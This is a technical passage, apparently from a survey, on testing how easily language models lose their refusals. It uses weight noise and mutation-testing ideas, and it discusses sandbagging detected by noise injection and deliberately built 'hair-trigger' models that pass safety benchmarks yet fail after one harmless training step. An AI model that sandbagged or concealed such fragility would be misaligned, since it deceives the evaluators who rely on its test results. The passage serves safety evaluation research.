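Noise can also raise scores on ability tests. Along one random direction, LLaMA2-7B-chat scored highest in algebra at α = 0.2 and slightly above the original model in foreign policy at α = 0.15. These gains may well be luck, because the best of 20 noisy scores will often beat the original by a little.

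A larger rise in the score could be a sign that the original model was sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2025) reports that noise can reveal abilities hidden in this way. One plausible reason is that a sandbagging model needs both the ability and the behaviour that conceals it, so the score rises if noise disrupts the concealment first.

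In a fragility test, a mutant can therefore give more dangerous answers than the original either because it has stopped refusing or because it has stopped pretending that it can't help. A test that counts only refusals would miss the second change if the original gave deliberately useless answers instead of refusing. Comparing the quality of the answers as well as the number of refusals would help to tell the two changes apart.

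## Equivalent mutants: changed weights, unchanged behaviour

Some mutants neither lose nor gain safety behaviour. The extreme case is the equivalent mutant, which behaves identically to the original, so no test can kill it. Neural networks have exactly equivalent mutants, as software does, but random noise almost never produces one. Two networks that behave identically can still differ in how easily further training changes them.

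### Equivalent mutants in software

Equivalence can depend on code outside the altered line. This loop prints the numbers from 0 to 9:

```python
i = 0
while i < 10:
    print(i)
    i = i + 1
```

If a mutation operator changes `i < 10` to `i != 10`, the loop still prints 0 to 9 and stops, because `i` rises by one each time and can't skip 10. If `i` rose by three instead, it would jump from 9 to 12 and the mutant would run forever.

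No procedure can recognise every equivalent mutant. If one could, we could take any program that prints nothing, add a final line that prints 1, make a mutant that prints 2 instead, and use the procedure to check whether the two versions are equivalent. They behave differently only if the program reaches the final line, so the result would reveal whether the program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

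Unrecognised equivalent mutants lower the mutation score. Suppose 20 of 100 mutants are equivalent and the tests kill 72. The correct score is 72/80, or 90%, but a tester who can't identify the equivalent mutants gets 72%, and even perfect tests would get only 80%. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 4% to 39% of mutants are equivalent, which would limit the highest possible uncorrected score to between 61% and 96%. Assuming instead that all 28 survivors in the example are equivalent raises the score to 100% and hides eight real gaps in the tests.

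The same team compared methods for detecting equivalent mutants on 3,302 pairs of original and mutant code in Java and 1,088 in C. The learning-based methods were trained on half of the pairs. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the equivalent and non-equivalent classes. F1 combines precision, the share of mutants assigned to a class that belong to it, with recall, the share of mutants in a class that the method finds.

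| Method | Java | C |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the compiled programs (best version) | 50.8% | 10.1% |
| Conventional machine learning (best) | 72.2% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4, asked directly | 53.6% | 19.4% |
| Language model fine-tuned for the task (best) | 86.6% | 91.6% |

For comparison, a detector that always gave the more common answer would score about 46% in Java and 45% in C. GPT-4's score in C is close to the 14% it would have got by calling every mutant different, so it must have given that answer nearly every time. That version of GPT-4 dates from June 2023, and newer models may do far better. Comparing compiled programs scored low partly because the researchers counted every program that failed to compile as a mistake.

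The results from fine-tuning may overstate performance. The researchers split the pairs at random, so mutants of the same few programs almost certainly appear in both the training and the test data. In C, 83% of the pairs were equivalent, a far higher share than a tester would normally see.

### Exact equivalents in a neural network

These detectors analyse code, so they can't be applied to a list of weights. But some weight changes provably leave the model's behaviour unchanged because of how its layers fit together.

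The table shows a network and four equivalents, each with an input of 3. The original network has one input, two hidden neurons (neurons between the input and the output) and one output. The first hidden neuron multiplies the input by 2 and the second by 1. ReLU, a common activation function, then turns negative results into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output is 5 times the first hidden value minus 4 times the second.

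| Version | Weights in | Hidden values | Weights out | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1 | 6, 3 | 5, −4 | 30 − 12 = 18 |
| Neurons swapped | 1, 2 | 3, 6 | −4, 5 | −12 + 30 = 18 |
| Layer rescaled by 10 | 20, 10 | 60, 30 | 0.5, −0.4 | 30 − 12 = 18 |
| One neuron rescaled by 10 | 20, 1 | 60, 3 | 0.5, −4 | 30 − 12 = 18 |
| Matrix and inverse | 3, 1 | 9, 3 | 5, −9 | 45 − 27 = 18 |

Swapping hidden neurons leaves the output unchanged because the output is a sum, and the order of its terms doesn't matter. A layer with ten hidden neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. The swap has to include both the incoming and the outgoing weights. Swapping only the outgoing weights would change the output to −24 + 15 = −9, producing an ordinary mutant.

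Rescaling works because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor. If a neuron's total becomes ten times larger, its hidden value does too, and dividing the outgoing weight by ten cancels the change.

The last version multiplies the first layer's weights, $W_1$, by the inverse of a matrix $A$, and the second layer's weights, $W_2$, by $A$ itself:

$$(W_2 A)(A^{-1} W_1) = W_2 W_1, \qquad \text{here with } A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

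This works for any invertible matrix, provided that no activation function acts between the two layers. (In the example ReLU does no harm, because both incoming weights stay positive.)

Language models have such symmetries as well. Chen and colleagues mention two. First, neurons can be reordered within the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. Second, attention, which relates tokens to one another, compares two lists of numbers called a query and a key, and the result stays the same if both rotate together. Llama and Qwen models also allow rescaling, even though they don't use plain ReLU. In each feed-forward block, one table of weights can grow by any factor if the next table shrinks by the same factor.

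### Noise that no benchmark can detect

Random noise almost never produces an exactly equivalent mutant. For positive inputs, the small network multiplies its input by 2 × 5 − 1 × 4 = 6. A mutant can be equivalent only if its four weights still combine to exactly 6, and random changes almost always give another value, such as 5.99 or 6.02.

The one exception is noise so small that rounding removes it. Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 would usually leave a weight of that size unchanged. A tester should therefore check that the stored weights changed before treating a surviving mutant as evidence of a sturdy model.

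Many mutants made by adding noise to a model's weights score the same as the original on a benchmark. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores for mathematics and basic language ability stayed at 0.84 and 0.76 with noise up to a standard deviation of 0.0015, and its safety score was perfect over part of that range. Strict equivalence is of little use here because it excludes mutants that refuse just as well in different words.

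### Equivalence within a tolerance

A more useful definition allows a small difference. A mutant with weights θ′ is equivalent to the original θ within a tolerance τ if

$$\left|\,\text{ASR}(\theta') - \text{ASR}(\theta)\,\right| < \tau$$

where ASR is the true attack success rate over a stated distribution of requests. Unlike the σ-basin, this definition applies to one mutant at a time, and it counts gains as well as losses. Its weakness is that equal rates can hide different failures. If two models each fulfil 10% of harmful requests but not the same ones, they disagree on 20% of requests. A tester who cares about this can set a limit on the share of requests with different verdicts instead.

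An ordinary significance test can't establish equivalence, because it can only provide evidence against the assumption that there is no difference. As Rauba and colleagues point out about their own test, failing to find a difference doesn't show that two models' answers follow the same distribution. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the mutant differs by at least τ, and the tester has to gather enough evidence to reject it. One simple method is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check that it lies entirely between −τ and τ, which keeps the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence to about 5%.

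The table applies both tests to an invented mutant that gives harmful answers to 11% of requests, compared with 10% for the original. The tolerance is five percentage points, and the calculation treats the two models' answers as independent.

| Requests per model | Harmful answers (original, mutant) | 90% interval for the rise, in points | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
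| 100 | 10, 11 | −6.1 to 8.1 | No | Not shown |
| 2,000 | 200, 220 | −0.6 to 2.6 | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | 2,000, 2,200 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes | Yes |

With 20,000 requests, the mutant is both significantly different and equivalent within the tolerance, because the difference is real but too small to matter. With 100 requests, the tester learns very little, since even a rise from 10 harmful answers to 18 would not be significant. A tester who took "no significant difference" as proof of equivalence could classify almost any mutant as equivalent by sending fewer requests.

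Even a mutant that refuses all 50 test requests could still fulfil up to almost 6% of similar requests, at 95% confidence. If it refuses all 300 in a larger test, that limit falls to 1%. A fragility test should therefore sort mutants into three groups: damaged, equivalent within the tolerance, and undetermined because there is too little evidence.

### Identical behaviour before training, different behaviour after

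A later edit can make two equivalent programs behave differently. The loops with `i < 10` and `i != 10` behave identically until someone changes the step from 1 to 3. Mutation testing can ignore this because it evaluates tests of the current program, and a programmer can read the line before editing it. In a neural network, the training algorithm calculates the edit to each weight from the other weights, and no person chooses it. The same training example can therefore change two equivalent networks in different ways.

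The small network shows how. For an input of 1, every version gives 6. Suppose we train the original and the layer-rescaled version for one step on the same example, in which the right answer is 5. Gradient descent, the basic training method, changes each weight in proportion to its influence on the error. With a step size of 0.01:

| | Weights in | Weights out | Output for an input of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
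| Original, after the step | 1.95, 1.04 | 4.98, −4.01 | 5.54 |
| Rescaled, after the step | 19.995, 10.004 | 0.3, −0.5 | 1.00 |

The original moves about halfway to the right answer, and the rescaled version goes far past it.

In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) use this effect to prove a theorem about safety. They call a model statically aligned if it never gives an answer from a list of forbidden ones, and robust to a set of training examples if it stays aligned after one gradient step on them, whatever the step size. Under mild conditions, for any list of forbidden answers and any set of training examples, static alignment does not imply robustness, and no test based only on inputs and outputs can certify robustness, even with unlimited queries.

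The proof takes a robust model and builds a twin that gives the same output for every input but produces a forbidden answer after one step. It uses two linear layers and an invertible matrix $A$, as in the table of equivalents. Let $x_0$ be the harmful request, η the step size, and $\bar{x}$ the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the model's error on it. The robust model's first layer turns $\bar{x}$ into $a = W_1\bar{x}$ and $x_0$ into $b = W_1x_0$, and the number $k = \bar{x}^\top x_0$ measures how much the two inputs overlap. If the twin's output for $x_0$ was $y$ before the step, it is now

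$$y + \eta^2 k\,W_2 a - \eta\left(k\,W_2 S W_2^\top + a^\top S^{-1} b\right), \qquad S = AA^\top$$

The output before training, $y$, doesn't depend on *A*, so no question could reveal which matrix the builder chose. The output after training does depend on *A*, through *S*. If the builder makes *S* very small in one direction, its inverse becomes very large in that direction, and the term containing $S^{-1}$ can change the output by as much as the builder likes. The choice of direction determines whether the output rises or falls. So for any output, including the forbidden one, the builder can choose a matrix that produces it after training.

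Two of the mild conditions are that the model makes some error on the training examples, since otherwise it would have nothing to learn, and that the training inputs have something in common with the harmful request. A second theorem extends the argument to many forbidden answers at once and shows that the number a network can hide may grow in proportion to its number of hidden neurons.

The formal proof covers a simple network in which training changes only the last two layers. It shows that such twins exist, but it does not show that any actual language model is one.

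### The experiments on language models

Bakman and colleagues therefore also built fragile versions of two real models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They tested each model before and after a single gradient step on harmless data, with a step size of 0.0001. The main update used 32 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They also tried other Alpaca examples, a similar collection called Dolly, and GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The table shows the share of answers to AdvBench's harmful requests that Llama Guard 3 classified as safe.

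| Model | Before | After Alpaca | After other Alpaca examples | After Dolly | After GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Llama, fragile | 95.4% | 8.5% | 9.4% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
| Mistral, original | 85.2% | 80.9% | 85.1% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral, fragile | 94.8% | 4.4% | 23.2% | 8.0% | 85.3% |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral model scored as safer than the original on AdvBench, so a developer choosing between them by that score would have picked the fragile one.

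The effect extended beyond refusal. One step on Alpaca cut the fragile Llama model's accuracy on trivia questions from 55% to 6%, because it began to give false answers. In a separate privacy test, fragile versions of both models revealed none of the supposedly forgotten information before the step and all of it afterwards, while their general knowledge stayed largely intact. More training only partly repaired the damage. After 200 steps on the Alpaca examples, the fragile Llama model still gave safe answers to only 18.5% of the AdvBench requests.

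The GSM8K mathematics problems did much less harm, so a developer who tried a single step on them would probably have missed the weakness. But one step on the same problems exposed the weakness in a fragile Llama model built for a step ten times larger. GPT-4o-mini rated that model's answers to AdvBench 4.85 on average, on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful).

These models scored differently from the originals before the update, so thorough questioning could in principle tell them apart. But Bakman and colleagues argue that a builder could make a fragile model pass any fixed benchmark. They don't claim that ordinary training produces such models. A member of the team considers this unlikely in a post about the work, *LLM Misalignment Can be One Gradient Step Away*, and asks for new tests that examine the weights.

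Fragility is therefore a property of the weights, not of the input–output behaviour. Two models can give the same response to every request and still differ in fragility, so behavioural tests of the unmodified model can't certify that it is sturdy. Perturbing the weights at least tests them directly.

### Whether random noise would expose a fragile model

Bakman and colleagues report no test with random noise, and there are reasons to expect either result. In the small network, noise reveals the more sensitive version. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every weight typically changes the output for an input of 1 by 0.7 in the original and by 2.2 in the layer-rescaled version.

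A training step moves a large model's weights in one coordinated direction, while random noise spreads across all directions. In a model with 3.2 billion weights, only about 1/57,000 of a random change's length lies along any given direction. Noise might therefore have to be tens of thousands of times larger than the training step to push the model equally far in the dangerous direction, and it could break the model's other abilities first.

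Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee that connects noise and training, but it covers only tiny changes. Let *p* be the average safety score of the noisy copies, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and *d* the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights. After fine-tuning, the average score of noisy copies is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability under the bell curve. With *p* = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed score falls to 50% at a distance of only 0.0038. Chen and colleagues measured a distance of 3.14 for an ordinary fine-tuning run on Alpaca, about 800 times as far. The guarantee also applies to noisy copies of the fine-tuned model and not to the fine-tuned model itself.

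These arguments are less conclusive than a direct experiment, which would add the same noise to the original and fragile versions of both models and compare how much refusal behaviour each version retains. If the results matched, a fragility score based on random noise would miss this weakness. Using a trial training step as the mutation operator would catch it for some update sets, but the GSM8K results show that the choice of data matters.

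### The rescaling objection

If equivalent networks react differently to noise, a fragility score depends partly on which of the equivalent sets of weights a network happens to have. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) made this objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to the older idea that networks work better on new data if training ends in a flat region, where small weight changes hardly affect the loss. They proved that rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make the region arbitrarily sharp in its steepest direction without changing the network's outputs. Measuring the volume of the whole low-loss region doesn't help, because the region includes endless rescaled copies of the network, which give every network an infinite score.

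The usual reply is to scale the noise to each layer's weights, as VISAGE does. The table shows a test of this on the five equivalent networks. The three noise columns give the typical change in output for an input of 1 and noise of 0.1. The last column gives the fall in output after the single training step described earlier.

| Version | Equal noise on every weight | Layer-scaled noise | Noise proportional to each weight | Fall after one training step |
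|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Neurons swapped | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Layer rescaled | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| One neuron rescaled | 2.0 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Matrix and inverse | 1.1 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

Layer-scaled noise handles the rescaling of a whole layer, but it fails when only one neuron changes scale, because that neuron's large incoming weight inflates the noise on its neighbour. Noise proportional to each weight handles both of these cases, but not the matrix case. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) offers a flatness measure meant to avoid such problems. Dinh and colleagues doubt that flatness means much without a specified parameterization of the network.

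A fragility score that was the same for all equivalent networks would also be wrong, though. Dinh and colleagues wanted to predict how a finished network performs on new data, and equivalent networks perform equally well. A fragility score should predict what happens when somebody changes the weights, and the equivalent networks respond differently to such changes. The layer-rescaled version moves about eleven times as far as the original in one training step, yet layer-scaled noise gives them the same score. Equal noise ranks all five versions in the same order as the training step does.

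When a user quantises a model, the rounding error usually grows with the weights, so multiplying a whole layer by ten doesn't change the relative error, and layer-scaled noise imitates quantisation better. A tester therefore has to match the scale of the noise to the change that users are likely to make.

A developer could also exploit the dependence. Converting the version with one rescaled neuron back into the original would cut its layer-scaled result from 8.1 to 1.4 without changing any answer. A tester could prevent this by first converting every model to a standard form, for example one in which each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have the same norm. But the score would then apply to the converted weights rather than the ones people download.

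## Whether random mutants predict real damage to safety training

A developer who measures fragility with random noise is using artificial faults to learn about real ones: ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning on harmful examples, quantisation and deliberate tampering. Mutation testing also uses artificial faults to learn about real ones, and it relies on two hypotheses. The competent programmer hypothesis is that real faults are small, and the coupling effect is that tests which catch small faults also catch most larger ones.

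For a safety-trained model, the competent programmer hypothesis is the assumption that real changes leave the weights close to where they started. The equivalent of the coupling effect depends on what the tester is grading. If it is a list of harmful requests, the requests that expose damage in noisy copies of the model must also expose it in fine-tuned copies. Grading models requires that those that lose their refusals soonest under noise also lose them soonest under fine-tuning. Ranking models by their response to noise could therefore give the wrong order even if noise is good enough for grading requests.

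### Mutants and real faults in software

In ordinary software, the evidence for coupling is good. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs. They searched each project's history for changes that developers had marked as bug fixes, kept the faults they could reproduce, and removed unrelated edits by hand so that each faulty version differed from the repaired one only by the fix. They paired test suites that differed only in one test, which exposed the fault, and made 230,000 mutants of the repaired programs.

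Common mutation operators produced coupled mutants for 73% of the real faults. Another 10% would have needed a new or stronger operator, and 17% had no coupled mutants at all. Test suites that killed more mutants also detected more real faults, even after the researchers controlled for how much of the code each suite ran.

Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, did a similar analysis of 1,502 high-priority bugs at Google. For each bug, they mutated the lines that the fix changed, in both the faulty and the repaired code. They counted a mutant as coupled if it survived the old tests but failed the test that developers added to expose the bug. Of the bugs, 1,043 (about 70%) had a coupled mutant. A developer who had seen that mutant survive and written a test for it would probably have caught the bug.

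They also examined 50 of the bugs without a coupled mutant. For 27 of these, a stronger or additional operator could have produced one. For the other 23, no obvious operator exists, for instance because the mistake was in a configuration or a specification. They conclude that mutation testing can show whether programmers implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether they chose the right one.

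This is a lenient standard, because one coupled mutant is enough and the Google team had about 260 mutants per bug. It makes sense for grading tests, since a single surviving mutant can show a developer where a test is missing. A fragility score averages over all the mutants, so it is useful only if the typical mutant is informative.

The evidence that real bugs are small is weaker. Stein and colleagues took 397 bugs from five Java projects and used a search program to look for a chain of mutations that would turn the repaired code back into the faulty code. The search fully recreated 14 of the 471 changed files with the eleven standard operators of a popular tool, and 27 after they added five more operators. Many bugs involved a call to another part of the program or a whole block of code, and a general-purpose operator has almost no chance of producing the right one.

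They still believe the hypothesis, because most of the chains of mutations they found were short. Extrapolating from the bugs they could at least partly recreate, they estimate that 40% of bugs would need four mutations or fewer and 80% would need twenty or fewer. Whether twenty mutations still counts as "close" to a correct program depends on the definition, and they accept that a strict one would reverse their conclusion. They also cite a larger study of more than 4,000 open-source projects, which concluded that most real bugs are not small changes of the kind typical mutation operators make.

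Mutation testing therefore seems to work even though most mutants don't look like real bugs. Stein and colleagues suggest that the coupling effect alone may be enough. By the same reasoning, random noise wouldn't have to resemble fine-tuning to predict its damage, as long as both damage the same models.

### Mutants and real faults in neural networks

Panichella and Liem doubt that either hypothesis carries over to machine learning. A neural network is mostly the product of a training algorithm, which follows a fixed procedure and would never duplicate a layer or swap an activation function, so mutants made in those ways represent errors that training can't produce. People can make serious mistakes when they choose the training data, but a biased dataset isn't a small error in one place, and no single example reveals it.

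They also find it unclear what a nearly correct model would be. A perfect score on the training data suggests overfitting, and a perfect score on new test data doesn't guarantee that the model behaves as intended. This objection matters less for a fragility score, which compares each mutant with the original model, however safe or unsafe the original is. Their doubt about the coupling effect is harder to dismiss, because without an agreed definition of a small mutant it isn't obvious what should be coupled to what.

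Researchers can measure coupling without settling that question. In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) compared mutants with 86 real bugs from four public collections. The bugs were mistakes in the training data or training program of classifiers with 3 to 29 layers, and each came with a repaired version. They mutated the repaired versions with two tools. DeepCrime alters the data or the program and then trains a new model, while DeepMutation++ alters the trained model.

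They trained each version five times. For each test input *t*, they calculated the share of mutant models, $m_t$, that got it wrong when the corresponding original got it right, and the same share for the models with the real bug, $f_t$. They then calculated two scores:

$$\text{coupling strength} = \frac{\sum_t \min(m_t, f_t)}{\sum_t m_t} \qquad \text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_t \min(m_t, f_t)}{\sum_t \max(m_t, f_t)}$$

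Suppose a mutant fails on three test inputs with probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and the buggy model fails on each with a probability of 0.6. Adding up the smaller of the two probabilities for each input gives 0.8, and adding up the larger gives 2.0. The mutant's own probabilities add up to 1.0. Coupling strength is therefore 0.8/1.0 = 0.8, and similarity is 0.8/2.0 = 0.4. Most of what exposes the mutant would also expose the bug, but the bug causes many failures that the mutant doesn't.

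The table shows how many of the 86 bugs each kind of mutant matched best, judged by the median mutant. The researchers ran DeepMutation++ at its default setting and at a range of strengths.

| | Mutated before training | Mutated after training, default setting | Mutated after training, range of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest coupling strength | 56 | 9 | 21 |
| Highest similarity | 64 | 1 | 21 |

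Ahmed and colleagues counted ties in favour of the mutants made before training, because these more often came very close to a real bug. But there were five to ten times as many of these mutants, so more close matches would be expected anyway. The ties don't explain the whole advantage of the mutants made before training, because it was also statistically significant in tests on the scores themselves.

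Coupling strength was moderately higher for operators applied before training than for those applied after it. Most operators applied before training had medians between 0.5 and 0.6, while the best operator applied after training reached about 0.5. Similarity was low for every operator, at 0.15 to 0.25 for those applied before training and under 0.20 for those applied after it. Gaussian noise on the weights did better than adding, copying or removing layers.

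All 86 bugs arose before training, which favours mutants also made before training. DeepMutation++ may also poorly represent changes made after training. In TensorMutation, the same researchers later found that random changes of a suitable length overlapped with real faults almost as much as retrained mutants did.

Fine-tuning is a form of training, so the closest equivalent of a DeepCrime mutant is a trial fine-tuning run on altered data. The study gives some reason to expect that such a run would resemble real damage more closely than noise does, although it tested only small classifiers, not refusals.

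### VISAGE and fine-tuning damage

Peng and colleagues directly tested whether their VISAGE score, the average safety of randomly perturbed copies, predicts what fine-tuning does to refusals. They fine-tuned two models on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples for five epochs, then gave each model all 520 AdvBench requests. The table shows the attack success rates.

| | LLaMA2-7B-chat | Vicuna-7B-v1.5 |
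|---|---|---|
| VISAGE score (higher is sturdier) | 85.32 | 73.26 |
| Before fine-tuning | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| After 10 harmful examples | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| After 50 harmful examples | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| After 100 harmful examples | 95.4% | 96.7% |

LLaMA2 has the higher VISAGE score and the lower attack success rate at every stage. Peng and colleagues conclude that VISAGE measures the risk of fine-tuning a model before it is fine-tuned, without assumptions about the data.

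Two models are far too few to support this, because a score unrelated to fine-tuning would still put them in the right order half the time. Peng and colleagues had ranked four models by VISAGE. If they had fine-tuned all four, a perfect match would have occurred by chance only 1 time in 24.

The ordinary safety test also ranked the two models correctly before fine-tuning, with starting rates of 0.2% and 2.5%, so VISAGE added nothing to the prediction. After ten examples, the rates had risen by almost the same amount, 85.0 and 86.7 points. Comparing LLaMA2 with LLaMA3 would be a better test, because the two measures rank them in opposite orders. VISAGE rates LLaMA3 as sturdier, but LLaMA3 fulfilled one more request than LLaMA2 before any perturbation.

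The differences after fine-tuning are also small. After fine-tuning on ten examples, Vicuna fulfilled 21 more requests than LLaMA2 out of 520, and chance would produce a gap that large about 5% of the time. After 100 examples, the gap was seven requests. These calculations account for chance in the answers but not in the fine-tuning. When Fraser and colleagues repeated a fine-tuning run with a different random seed, one model's score changed by nine points.

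Both models were also close to the maximum after ten examples, so the experiment could hardly have shown that one was sturdier. A more sensitive experiment would use weaker fine-tuning and record how much of it each model withstands before its attack success rate reaches, say, 20%.

The choice of training data mattered much more than the choice of model. Peng and colleagues also trained LLaMA2 on the 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 safe ones, and its attack success rate was 0.2%, compared with 95.4% after training on the harmful examples alone. A score that doesn't take the training data into account can't predict this difference.

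### Random, fine-tuning and worst-case directions

Chen and colleagues compared several directions for changing the weights of Qwen2.5-7B. They scaled each direction to the same length as their random noise and tested the model at points along it.

| Direction | How they found it | What happened along it |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Gaussian noise | Scores held inside the basin and collapsed outside |
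| Benign fine-tuning | From the original to its developer's long-context version | Much the same as random noise |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | One pass through the Alpaca instructions | Scores fell sooner and more steeply |
| Harmful fine-tuning | Ten training steps on AdvBench | Refusals collapsed quickly, and other abilities survived |
| Worst case | A search for the change that raises the loss most | Everything collapsed at the smallest step tested |

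Random noise therefore imitates the mildest fine-tuning fairly well but harmful fine-tuning poorly. In this model, noise destroys refusals and general ability at roughly the same distance from the original weights, whereas harmful fine-tuning leaves a model that still works but no longer refuses.

When the same experiment was run with two sets of programming examples, the width of the safety basin depended heavily on the data. Other researchers had found that a model fine-tuned to write code with hidden security flaws also began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Chen and colleagues calculated the direction in which those examples push Qwen2.5-7B's weights, and the direction for a control set with the same requests but secure code. The safety basin was much narrower along the direction for insecure code, while the basin for MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, was about equally wide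 along both.

These plots follow a straight line, often far past the fine-tuned model. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured how far fine-tuning moves the weights. They put the radius of the basin at 251, which is the length of a random noise vector with a standard deviation of 0.003 in each of 7.0 billion weights.

| From Qwen2.5-7B to | Distance | Share of the basin's radius |
|---|---|---|
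| Its long-context version | 152 | 61% |
| Its base version, before instruction and safety training | 26 | 10% |
| A copy fine-tuned on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 | 1.3% |
| A copy fine-tuned on Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 | 0.1% |
| A copy fine-tuned on AdvBench | 0.071 | 0.03% |

Fine-tuning usually keeps a model close to the original, as the premise assumes. An ordinary run on Alpaca moves the weights little more than a hundredth of the radius. If a typical weight is about 0.02, that distance is 0.2% of the model's norm, and the smallest perturbation used to compute a VISAGE score is about 25 times as large. There are exceptions, such as a version of a related mathematics model that was trained on DeepSeek's outputs and lies at a distance of 359 from its parent.

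However, a model can be close to the original and still be unsafe. All the training that taught the base model to refuse harmful requests moved its weights a distance of only 26, so the base model itself lies well inside the radius of the safety basin. That radius applies only to random directions, and the direction back to the base model isn't random.

The harmful run is harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues don't state whether the AdvBench copy at a distance of 0.071 came from the run whose direction made refusals collapse. The table therefore doesn't prove that such a short move is enough to cause that collapse.

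They argue that noise sets an upper limit on the damage from benign fine-tuning, because training meant to improve a model should hurt it less than noise does. In support, they found that small models trained to withstand noise also forgot less in later fine-tuning, although that experiment measured language ability, not refusals. The argument also depends on a narrow definition of "benign", which covers only training on data similar to the model's original data. This excludes Alpaca, and the Alpaca direction did more damage than noise of the same length.

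Liu and colleagues' tests of Llama-3-8B-Instruct suggest that noise matched to quantisation by its effect on fluency can underestimate the loss of refusals, even though rounding errors look much like noise, which should make quantisation an easier case. All three judges found more harmful answers after rounding to 4 bits than after the mildest weight noise, although the noise raised perplexity more. The HarmBench classifier counted 63 harmful answers out of 300 after rounding and 44 out of 300 after noise, a difference that chance would produce about 4% of the time. This evidence comes from one model and one method of rounding.

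### Why noise rarely points in a harmful direction

The difference between noise and fine-tuning follows from the number of weights. Take a random direction of length 1 in a space with *d* dimensions. The squares of its *d* components add up to 1, and no component is special, so each square averages 1/*d*. The typical size of a component is therefore

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{7.6 \times 10^9}} \approx \frac{1}{87{,}000}$$

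for a model with 7.6 billion weights. The same is true of any direction fixed in advance, including one that leads straight to a model that no longer refuses.

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 on each of those weights has a total length of about 260, but it typically moves the model only 260/87,000, or 0.003, along any one harmful direction. The AdvBench run moved the weights 0.071 along its own direction, about 24 times as far as the noise does, and the longer Alpaca run moved them about 1,000 times as far. To match even the AdvBench run along that one direction, the noise would need a standard deviation of 0.071, which is more than three times the size of a typical weight and far above the level at which the model would stop working.

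Peng and colleagues encountered this effect when they tried to plot a model's path during fine-tuning. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to that path and shows almost none of the movement, so they plotted along the line from the initial weights to the final ones.

If a model had only one harmful direction, random noise would almost never reveal it. Noise does eventually break refusals, so there must be a great many harmful directions. Noise moves the model a total distance of about $\sigma\sqrt{k}$ across *k* perpendicular harmful directions. With σ = 0.003, this distance is 0.071 when *k* is about 560, and 3.14 when *k* is about 1.1 million (only 0.014% of all dimensions).

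A score based on noise therefore reflects how many harmful directions a model has and how steep they are on average. Fine-tuning moves the weights in the one direction set by its data, which an attacker can choose. Two models could have equally wide safety basins even if one has a far steeper worst direction. The models in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, built to lose their refusals after one harmless training step, may be an extreme case.

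Weights also differ in how much they matter to refusal. Wei and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal depends far more on small sets of weights chosen for their role in it than on random sets.

### What the smoothing guarantee promises

Chen and colleagues' guarantee for noisy copies holds for weight changes in every direction, including the most damaging one. It comes from randomised smoothing, a technique that replaces a model's score with the average score of its noisy copies. The theorem sets a minimum for the average after fine-tuning, based on the average before fine-tuning and how far the weights move relative to σ, the standard deviation of the noise.

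The noisy copies form a cloud around the original weights. Fine-tuning moves the centre of the cloud without changing its shape. In the worst case, all the unsafe copies lie beyond a flat boundary, and fine-tuning moves straight towards it. If 10% of the copies are unsafe, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre. With σ = 0.003, a move of length 0.003 is one standard deviation, so it leaves the boundary 0.28 standard deviations away. About 39% of the new cloud lies beyond the boundary, so the guaranteed safety score is 61%.

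| Distance the weights move | Guaranteed safety score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 83% |
| 0.003 | 61% |
| 0.006 | 24% |
| 0.010 | 2% |
| 0.071 (AdvBench run) | practically 0% |
| 3.14 (longer Alpaca run) | practically 0% |

The guarantee covers only much smaller weight changes than those in any of the fine-tuning runs that Chen and colleagues measured. More testing would hardly extend it. Even if all 100,000 of their samples had been safe, they could claim a score of only about 99.995% with 99% confidence, and the guarantee would still fall to 50% at a distance of 0.012. Stronger noise would extend it, but σ would have to be about 2.45, more than a hundred times a typical weight, to keep the guarantee at 50% for the longer Alpaca run, starting from 90%.

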